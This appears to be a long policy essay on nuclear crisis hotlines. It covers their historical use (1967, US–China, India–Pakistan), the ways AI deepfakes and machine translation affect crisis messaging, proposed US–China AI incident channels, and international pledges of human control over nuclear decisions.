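The best record of the Washington-Moscow link in use comes from the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. On the first morning, 5 June, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Johnson. The archive entry for Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967) gives the time of the message as 7:47 a.m. Washington time and Johnson's reply as 8:57. The White House had no terminal, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a quick connection from the Pentagon.

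The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* calls this the first substantive message on the link. The Arms Control Association dates the link's first use to the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Both could be right if the 1963 message was only a brief notice.

The two leaders exchanged 20 messages during the war. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the Washington time of three exchanges on the last day.

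| Step | First exchange | Second exchange | Third exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow sent its message | 8:48 | 9:44 | 11:31 |
| Johnson received a translation | 9:05 | 10:05 | 11:43 |
| Johnson approved a reply | 9:30 | 10:50 | 11:54 |
| Washington sent the reply | 9:39 | 10:58 | 11:58 |
| Total time | 51 minutes | 74 minutes | 27 minutes |

Johnson took 11 to 45 minutes to approve each reply. Transmission, translation and delivery took another 16 to 29 minutes, and the Soviets still had to translate his reply. Johnson also worked from quick translations. On 8 June he received one at 10:31, but the official version was not ready until 12:35, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of State Department documents.

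The messages began calmly, with Johnson promising in his first reply to use American influence to end the fighting. By 10 June Kosygin was complaining that Johnson's assurances about Israeli operations in Syria were "not borne out". He threatened Soviet military action if the war did not stop within hours, and warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

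Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. But Kosygin could have sent the same threat through an embassy, and Johnson would have had less time to respond before the Soviet deadline. The hotline also let both leaders say repeatedly that they wanted a ceasefire. It probably helped overall, although Israel's decision to stop fighting may have mattered more than their messages.

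### Beijing's unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The two countries' leaders had a hotline, although their defense ministries did not get one until 2008. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the Americans called on the leaders' hotline and China did not answer. China held the crew for 11 days while diplomats negotiated their release.

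Karson and Koh say the same happened after NATO accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Walker and Facini report only that the hotline was not used. The difference matters because a government that never received a call did not choose to refuse one.

The United States and China had a defense line by February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Pentagon said it had immediately asked for a call between the defense secretary and China's defense minister, but China declined. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the line but left it dormant, as it had during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. China also canceled other military talks because of that visit.

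The hotlines had no effect in either incident because nobody had a conversation on them. Both incidents were far less dangerous than a nuclear alarm. Chinese leaders might answer if they thought a missile was in flight, but Washington has no evidence from past crises that they would.

China's refusals seem to reflect policy as well as anger. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote a Chinese paper from August 2023 that argues preventing crises should come before controlling them. It accuses unnamed countries of "inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. On this view, American surveillance flights near China's coast are the problem, and a hotline that makes them safer also makes them easier to continue. An American official could answer that the flights will continue anyway, so pilots on both sides would be safer if China answered the hotline.

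### A stray missile and a ceasefire

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It entered Pakistani airspace at 6:43 p.m. and landed seven minutes later, according to *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. Pakistani officials say India did not inform them through any channel, including the military hotline. Unnamed Indian sources say it did, but CASS, a Pakistani think tank, points out that no official Indian statement mentions such a message. India publicly acknowledged the launch on 11 March.

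India first cited a technical malfunction. Kadidal (2022) reported that its air force later blamed three officers for departing from procedure and dismissed them. According to *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, the air force told an Indian court in 2024 that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in.

A hotline message that evening might therefore have given the wrong cause. India could still have truthfully told Pakistan that the missile was Indian, that it was unarmed and that no more were coming. India probably had too little time to send this in the seven minutes before the missile landed, but enough to send it before Pakistani commanders decided how to respond. The missile hit no military target or civilians, and Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).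 During the fighting of May 2025, the same accident might have looked like part of an attack.

That fighting followed the killing of tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. After about three days of heavy missile and drone strikes, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May. The two sides agreed to stop, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India Agrees To Ceasefire* (2025). Within hours each accused the other of breaking the agreement, according to Michigan Public's *India and Pakistan accuse each other of violating ceasefire* (2025).

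The generals kept using the hotline. On 11 May India sent a message complaining of violations and threatening to answer any repetition "fiercely and punitively", according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The generals talked for about 45 minutes the next day, Aaj English TV reported. The ceasefire largely held after that.

The governments disagree about how much the first call achieved. WBUR's *India and Pakistan agree to a ceasefire in US-mediated talks* (2025) credits talks led by the United States. Kapoor's *Modi to Trump* (2025) reports that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi told President Trump that the two militaries had settled the matter directly. American pressure may have persuaded leaders to stop, and the generals' call may then have turned that decision into orders. In either case, the line helped end the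 fighting after three days but did not prevent it.

### Why a working line can fail

The person who answers a hotline may lack the authority to say anything useful. A duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived, but only a leader or someone acting for one can promise that no attack is under way. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant oversight from above. A faster connection saves little time if several senior officials have to approve each sentence.

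Setting up a call can also take too long. Karson and Koh report that the US-China defense line requires 48 hours' notice. That works for a planned conversation between ministers, but not for a missile alarm, because a missile would reach its target within about an hour.

A leader may also distrust a hotline message because earlier ones were meant to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as Kissinger later wrote. Jimmy Carter said his toughest message as president was one he sent on the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Such messages can be useful in diplomacy, but a government that mostly receives warnings on a line may read the next message as a threat even when the sender means to reassure.

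Another problem, according to Miller, is that a link between leaders bypasses most of their governments. This saves time, but it can cut out the intelligence analysts and regional specialists who might notice that a message is false or badly translated.

### Whether a call could beat a missile

In Bruce Blair's schedule, the president has about seven minutes to decide, starting ten minutes after launch. The fastest of the three exchanges on 10 June 1967 took 27 minutes. At that speed, the answer to a question sent at minute ten would arrive at minute 37, after the first explosions.

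In 1967, transmitting a hotline message took three to eight minutes, and translators needed another six to eight for a first version. Email has since removed most of the transmission time, and a translation team that was ready for a short question could work faster. Someone would still have to find the Russian president, who would need to ask the Russian forces what they had launched.

A country that launched by accident could get a message to the other side in time if it sent one without waiting to be asked. Its officers might know about the accident within seconds. If they were allowed to send a prepared notice through a center staffed around the clock, they might reach the other side before its president was briefed. The notice would then have to reach the warning crews, which did not happen with Norway's announcement in 1995.

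A hotline is better suited to explaining a real accidental launch than to exposing a false alarm caused by a sensor error. In September 1983 the United States could not have volunteered an explanation, because it did not know about the Soviet alarm. Only the Soviet Union could have started the conversation, and it would have had little reason to believe an American denial. Radar data would probably expose a sensor error more quickly and convincingly.

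A president who waits for proof of an attack has much more time to use the hotline, but its equipment would have to survive any attack. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist whom Miller cites, warned in 1991 that the hotline was "not designed to survive or function in a war environment". This is a serious weakness because leaders would need to communicate to limit or end a nuclear war. Ball was describing older equipment, and the backup circuits have since improved, but both capitals would be likely targets in a large nuclear war.

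### What the evidence can show

No one has measured how much hotlines reduce the risk of war. According to the Arms Control Association, governments have never released an official list of the times Washington and Moscow used theirs, so the public record covers only some of them. Nobody can observe how those crises would have gone without the hotline. A simple comparison of countries with and without hotlines would also mislead, because governments that get along better may be more willing to set one up and more likely to settle a dispute peacefully.

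The link apparently went unused during the false alarms of 1979 and 1995, which adds to the doubt. Miller also quotes an analysis of nuclear risks which concludes that hotlines work only if both sides trust that the person at the other end wants the crisis resolved. Countries that trust each other that much might have resolved the crisis without a hotline.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that there is little public evidence that the Risk Reduction Centers prevented a war. They support the centers because staff who exchange notices every day know the format, trust that a message is authentic and pass it on without debating whether to answer. The 2001 message about the American alert went through because the center was already open and staffed. The channel also kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when most other contacts had dwindled.

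Rose Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge of this system, because she helped build it as the chief US negotiator of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The 2001 message also went to a friendly government. Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day and might well have understood the alert without an explanation.

The record of India and Pakistan gives the habit argument mixed support. Nukta reports that their generals had used the military line before, including to exchange complaints and denials in 2016 and to commit jointly to a ceasefire in 2021. The line was available when both governments wanted to stop fighting in May 2025. But by Pakistan's account, India did not use it in March 2022 despite this earlier experience. Practice seems to make a line more reliable once a government has decided to talk, but it does not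 seem to make that decision more likely.

Militaries could test the claim more directly in a simulated crisis. They could give some teams a link they had used for weeks, others a link they had never tried, and the rest no link, then compare how often each group mistook an accident for an attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest the simpler measure of how quickly staff translate a routine notice and get it to the right agencies. This would show whether the system works but not whether anyone would believe the message.

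### After New START

New START gave Washington and Moscow most of their practice in exchanging messages. Under the treaty, each side notified the other of changes such as the movement of a missile or bomber, so that satellite images of the same activity would cause less alarm. In 2022 the American center sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891. Two older treaties on nuclear testing accounted for only 16 messages that year.

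Much of the message traffic under New START ended before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices on its own until June of that year. The expiry removed the legal basis for roughly 2,000 messages a year, but traffic probably fell little at the time. The main effect was to remove the chance that Russia would lift its suspension and resume sending notices.

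The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year and Trump declined. Accepting the offer would have capped the weapons but would not by itself have restored the notices. Lynn Rusten, an arms control specialist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, expects American knowledge of Russia's forces to "atrophy".

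The centers still handle notices of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and both governments said in 2023 that they would continue to use them for this. There appears to be no public count of the centers' messages since February 2026. If staff now exchange mostly line tests and occasional launch notices, they can still be confident that a message will get through, but they get far less practice in interpreting what the other side's forces are doing.

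## What AI changes in crisis communication

Someone sends a hotline message over a network, and the recipients check who sent it, translate it and decide whether to believe it. AI can speed up sending and translating. It also helps attackers who want to block or forge messages, although cryptography already protects well against forgery. Leaders' trust in the messages is much harder to protect, because a false story spread outside the hotline can make them doubt a genuine message.

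### Sending and carrying a message

Suppose a Russian test missile leaves its planned course and heads towards Alaska. A program connected to the test range's records could draft a notice giving the launch time, base and missile type, and an officer could approve it within seconds.

A language model drafting a notice may fill a gap with a plausible guess. If the draft included a landing point that nobody had calculated, American radars could contradict it within minutes, making an honest notice look like a lie. A form with a few blanks for facts that officers have confirmed would be nearly as fast and much safer.

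An attacker who cannot read or forge messages may still stop them by cutting cables, jamming satellites or breaking into the computers at either end. AI helps most with breaking into computers because it can search software for flaws quickly, though defenders can use the same tools. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes Yale's Paul Bracken, who warned that militaries plan to attack enemy communications without considering how this could escalate a crisis. Such an attack might also cut the line the enemy could have used to offer to stop.

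In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group, ran an exercise in Geneva about leaders losing communications during a nuclear crisis. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists worked through a scenario involving four fictional nuclear-armed countries. The crisis began when damage to undersea cables cut off the internet and secure military lines, and further failures followed.

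According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), participants found it harder and harder to tell deliberate deception from an accidental fault, and the choice between diplomacy and force depended on that distinction. They turned to social media and public speeches, but these also had credibility problems. Intermediaries and diplomats could help authenticate a message but could cause long delays.

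These are preliminary findings from one exercise, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is developing its own backup hotline. The exercise assumed that communications would fail, so it could not show how likely failure is, but it is better evidence of what happens afterwards. IST's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) treats accidental and adversarial failures as separate categories, but an officer with a dead line may be unable to tell which has occurred.

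### Proving who sent it

Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, warned that nearly anyone involved in a conflict could now generate deepfakes (realistic fake audio, video and text) of the other side's leaders. A fake voice would not work on a line that carries only encrypted text between fixed terminals, but an attacker might try to alter the text.

The 1963 hotline encrypted messages with random tapes, which kept them secret but did not by themselves prevent tampering. An interceptor who had guessed the exact wording of a message could have altered the encrypted characters so that "one" came out as "ten", without seeing the tape.

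A digital signature lets the receiver detect a forged or altered message. The sender's computer reduces the message to a short number and combines that number with a secret key to produce the signature. The receiver's computer checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. The two governments need to exchange public keys safely beforehand, much as their embassies once delivered the hotline's encryption tapes. Imitating a president's voice does not help an attacker forge a signature. The attacker would have to steal the key, take over the terminal or break the cryptography.

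Fake voices are more dangerous on ordinary calls between officials. IST reports that a Russian prankster posing as UN Secretary-General António Guterres got through to Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland. It counts the call as a deepfake, but a good mimic could have done the same without AI, because nobody had verified the caller. Baig, a researcher at a strategic studies center in Islamabad, describes a more recent case in which someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from Rubio's counterparts. Hanging up and calling back on a known number would defeat most such attempts, but staff may be reluctant to do that to someone who sounds like a head of government.

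A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not that the leader approved the message or that its contents are true.

### Translating it in seconds

Software can draft a fluent translation in seconds, while the translators of 1967 needed several minutes. That speed helps a president who has so little time to decide.

The fluency of machine translation can hide mistakes. A human translator who is unsure of a word can say so, while software usually picks one meaning without flagging the ambiguity. The Russian word *preduprezhdenie*, for example, can mean "warning" or "prevention". A message about "measures of *preduprezhdenie*" might refer to sirens and alerts, or to action that would stop an American attack before it began, which could sound like a threat to strike first.

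A common check is to translate the result back into the original language. This catches a missing sentence or a wrong number, but it could miss this error, because "prevention" can also translate back as *preduprezhdenie*. A better check would be to ask the software for other possible meanings and have a human translator compare them with the original. There appears to be no public test of how well translation software handles hotline messages, so nobody outside government can say how often such errors would occur.

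For the most urgent messages, governments could avoid translation by agreeing on phrases in both languages beforehand. *Securing the Signal* (Steins 2025), a report for IST, suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected".

### When a true message is not believed

Authentication can catch a forged message on the line. It cannot stop a false public story from making a genuine message unbelievable.

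In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that deepfakes could reach a president through official and unofficial routes. American officials trying to verify a warning might check foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news as well as classified data. A fake in any of these could make a Russian missile test look like the start of an attack. President Trump also sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and a president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

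Dumbacher cites two wartime deepfakes. One in 2022 showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and another in 2023 convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilization. Dumbacher does not claim that either changed a government's decision. A fake video can't produce a radar track, so it would probably have to coincide with a false alarm or a real launch to cause a nuclear response.

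Even so, the argument is sound, because a deepfake can do harm by making an attack seem more likely before any alarm sounds. Suppose that during a crisis American officials put the chance of a Russian attack at 1%. A fake video then appears of the Russian president ordering one. If the officials think such a video is ten times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one isn't, their estimate rises to about 9%.

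The Russian president now sends a denial with a valid signature. If 95% of innocent governments and 80% of attackers would send one, the denial lowers the chance of an attack only to about 8%. A denial that the Americans could check would help far more, such as one that pointed to bombers parked in the open and submarines still in port. If 95% of innocent governments but only 5% of attackers could pass that check, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why proof of the sender's identity may do little to reassure anyone.

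Governments can also spread false stories themselves. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose account Drollette (2026) summarizes in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the claim, partly to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. If a Russian official had repeated the claim on a hotline, tests of the message's authenticity would not have revealed that it was false.

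Forged documents could be harder to dismiss than forged videos. A forger could use AI to write a mobilization order in the right official style, along with a week of emails that appear to discuss it. Analysts might treat the emails as confirmation of the order, even though the same person produced both.

A large number of fakes can do damage even if nobody believes any of them. Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* starts from language models' ability to generate enormous volumes of text. Drollette quotes Lin's warning that AI could overload analysts. If 300 videos of supposed missile launches appeared in ten minutes, analysts could not check them all and might overlook the one that was real. Officials used to fakes might also dismiss a genuine video from the other side, which would make public statements a poor substitute for a broken hotline.

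Dumbacher recommends that intelligence agencies track the sources of AI-derived information and tell policymakers when data are synthetic or altered. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, already labels machine-generated content in its reports. Dumbacher also wants participants in critical national security calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. These measures are inexpensive and directly address the risk that synthetic or altered data will mislead policymakers.

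The article goes further and proposes keeping AI out of nuclear early warning, except for supporting tasks such as cybersecurity. The danger of deepfakes alone does not justify this, since a program that filters infrared tracks takes no input from social media. Dumbacher's separate worry about the lack of training data is a better reason. The article also wrongly states that Washington and Beijing have no hotline. Their leaders have had one since 1998, although China has not reliably answered it.

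### Four ways a line can fail

*Securing the Signal* describes four kinds of failure, two diplomatic and two technical. Only one of them depends on AI.

| Failure | Steins's example | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed rules for using the line | Russian threats on the Syria line | Shared rules, such as a promise to answer at any hour | Mistrust makes agreement slow |
| A government uses the line for threats or delay | China puts better security conditions before better communication | Shared rules and regular practice | Routine exchanges may reveal military activity |
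| Someone impersonates a leader | A fake video of Kyiv's mayor | Biometric checks of the sender | Privacy, politics and incompatible systems |
| An attack disables the line | Electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack | A hardened network with many routes | High cost, and rivals may see it as a threat |

In the Syrian case, Russia had begun using a line meant for coordination to send vague threats. It then warned American forces to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. Russia misread their intent, attacked anyway and suffered dozens of casualties. The line carried both messages, so better encryption or faster translation would not have helped.

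Biometric checks identify a person by a physical feature. Steins rates iris or retinal scans as highly secure with a low risk of misuse, and voiceprints as medium security with a high risk of misuse. Voiceprints are particularly poor protection against AI that imitates voices. Fingerprints fall between the two and would be easier for different countries to adopt.

A biometric check would work best as a lock on the device, alongside a digital signature on each message. The scan could then stay inside the sender's device, and no president would have to give a rival government an iris scan. But a device that only the president could unlock would be useless if the president died in the first attack. Each government would have to enroll successors and deputies too, which would give an attacker more people to target.

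### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed backup hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Eric Grosse, a former vice president for security at Google, suggested a new approach to hotlines at a 2019 workshop, and Nautilus Institute and its partners published the CATALINK design in 2020. The system would supplement existing hotlines and connect some leaders who have none.

Each leader would have a "Puck", a small computer that only encrypts and sends short text messages, and possibly images and voice. It would have as few parts as possible, because each additional chip or program could contain a fault or a hidden back door. The designers want it to be open source "down to the silicon", so that each government's engineers could inspect the hardware as well as the software. The system would have to confirm that the right person was at the keyboard.

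The messages would travel over a mesh network, in which each station can pass a message to several others. If an attacker destroyed one station, the message would take a different route. The network would use many radio frequencies and stay on permanently. The designers want it to keep working through power cuts, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. A third component, the "Broker", would connect the Puck to the network. The Puck would encrypt each message before sending it, so the leaders would not have to trust every station along the way.

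CATALINK is at an early stage. In 2020 the next step was to build a prototype, and in March 2026 Institute for Security and Technology staff still called the system a "blueprint". The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the work, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted the design.

According to the 2020 report, governments may not want to rely on a communications system developed by another country or a private company. Publishing the design helps only partly, because inspectors also have to confirm that each device matches it. Governments could build their own Pucks to a common standard, but then each would have to trust that the others' devices were secure.

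More fundamentally, no device can make a leader reply. David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that hotlines depend on trust and on people who already have authority to speak. CATALINK would be most useful to two governments that wanted to talk after losing their other lines, perhaps to end a nuclear war.

### Why an AI accident may need its own channel

A 2024 Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes a hypothetical case in which an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might then want to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions were unintended.

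The Chinese officer who answered would need to know whether the operators had lost control, whether they could shut the machine down and whether someone had hacked it. An officer trained to discuss ships and aircraft might not know whether the answers were plausible. After an accidental missile launch, a government can often promise that no more missiles will follow. It is harder to promise that a software failure won't happen again, because hundreds of other machines may be running the same faulty version.

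It can also be unclear who launched an attack. If criminals stole an American AI model and used it to attack Chinese power stations, investigators might trace the attack to the model before they or the US government knew who was running it.

In 2026, Karson and Koh of the policy institute IAPS proposed that the United States and China set up a channel to notify each other of urgent AI incidents. They identified four gaps in existing lines.

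| Gap | Problem with existing lines | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The defense line requires 48 hours' notice | Send notices to technical staff without waiting for senior politicians |
| Expertise | Staff may not understand an AI failure | Pair diplomats with AI specialists |
| Protocols | The governments share no definitions or procedures | Agree on a standard notice and on when to use it |
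| Resilience | Political disputes have interrupted contact | Use civilian agencies and exchange routine messages |

The US State Department could run the channel with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. The channel would be voluntary and limited to technical facts. It would cover only incidents that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude a model that slowly became less accurate.

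Karson and Koh would use other mechanisms for incidents that are clearly adversarial and attributed to a state. That should make the channel easier to agree on, but governments may not know in the first hour whether an incident was hostile. The rules would therefore have to let a government report an incident before anyone had decided who was responsible.

A channel with civilian hosts is also better suited to handling the theft of a chatbot than the loss of a military drone. To address this, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue between military and civilian specialists in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Existing defense channels would adapt to handle military AI in the physical world.

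Expertise is probably the hardest gap to close. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an earlier AI channel, which began in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of US administration mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. It also says that both governments still lack institutions with technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over them. Even with excellent equipment, a new channel could therefore connect people who have to consult someone else before they can respond.

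### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping made two separate commitments on crisis communication, one covering AI incidents and the other their militaries.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version refers to an AI dialogue and a channel "for AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version places it "in November 2026".

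In a real alert, the two governments' different terms for AI could cause a misunderstanding. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's published English text does not use it. Many people understand superintelligence to mean a machine far more capable than any human. A Chinese duty officer who put an American message about an "SI incident" through translation software might conclude that such a machine was out of control, when the Americans meant that an ordinary program had failed.

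The Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Neither commitment appears to have been fulfilled by early December. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But the next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the incident channel as still under development. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models.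 On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There is no public sign that the channel has since opened.

The militaries kept talking about the other commitment. Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which does not mention a signing. On 15 November, *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian-language article, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum. The report's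 unnamed sources said the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month.

Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen, but there appears to be no public report that their governments signed the memorandum there or afterwards. Naval officers from the two countries held separate safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on an agenda for 2027, but it does not mention the memorandum.

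## Agreements and design rules that could limit the danger

Governments have found it easier to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to set rules for the information software may give those people. The promise requires them to give up almost nothing, and no rival can check whether they keep it. Safeguards that would do more to reduce the danger from false alarms would require governments to spend more money, reveal secrets or give up some of their ability to fire quickly.

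### Pledges that a person will decide

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A US policy document that October extended the promise to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters most for early warning, because warning systems inform leaders.

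Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, later said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China agreed to a narrower statement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It did not cover the information used to make that decision.

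Congress also adopted a narrowly worded statement of policy in the defense authorization act for 2025. It declared that AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear orders takes "positive human actions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it never became law.

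The newest understanding is also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would clearly count as a major military action, but a mistaken report of an attack might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

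| Pledge | What people must control | Does it cover early warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, but without saying how closely people must check the software |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defense authorization act for 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | No |
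| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, but without defining control |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Major military actions | Unclear |

If a program mistook sunlight for missiles, an officer passed on its assessment, and a president ordered a launch, nobody would have broken the pledge that Biden and Xi made, because a person made the decision. The officer's approval might also satisfy the 2022 pledge, since "human control and involvement" could mean anything from studying the raw data to pressing a button. None of the pledges requires the conditions that make approval a real check, such as enough time to assess the warning and access to evidence that did not pass through the software.

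American forces already use AI in ways the pledges permit. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams".

Governments also have no shared definition of human control, according to the comparison of official statements in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The United States promises a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for other autonomous weapons. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems. The commander of Russia's land-based missile force said in December 2024 that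 replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out for the future.

Compliance would be very hard to verify even with clear definitions. No nuclear-armed state will let a rival inspect the software in its command system, and even if one did, an update could change the software the next day. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made a similarly unverifiable promise to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, although crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

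Even without benchmarks, pledges offer some protection against automatic launch systems. An officer or official who objects to such a system can point to a published policy, and a government that wanted one would have to abandon its promise or hide the system from its own legislature. Some experts whom Su and colleagues cite are therefore too harsh when they say that such pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety". But the pledges offer much less protection against a false alarm that a person believes.

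### The UN vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution proposed by Mexico. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

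The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. Argentina and Burundi had joined those six in opposing the draft in committee, Bjertén and Varella (2025) reported in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

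France, Britain and the United States said they could not support the resolution because it ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. The criticism is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. AI that filters out false missile tracks well might also make warning safer. But the criticism doesn't fully explain why the three governments voted against a demand so close to their own 2022 pledge instead of abstaining, as China did.

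The American vote may also reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI. Explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI, the US warned of "a global governance regime" for a critical technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan complained that the text covered only command systems and overlooked differences in how countries run them.

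Some governments without nuclear weapons object to pledges of human control for a different reason. They worry that such pledges could seem to approve of nuclear use as long as a human orders it. Su and colleagues report that this concern led the United States to leave a sentence on nuclear weapons out of a 2023 declaration on military AI. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the UN resolution but said it did so "not as a license" for any use of nuclear weapons.

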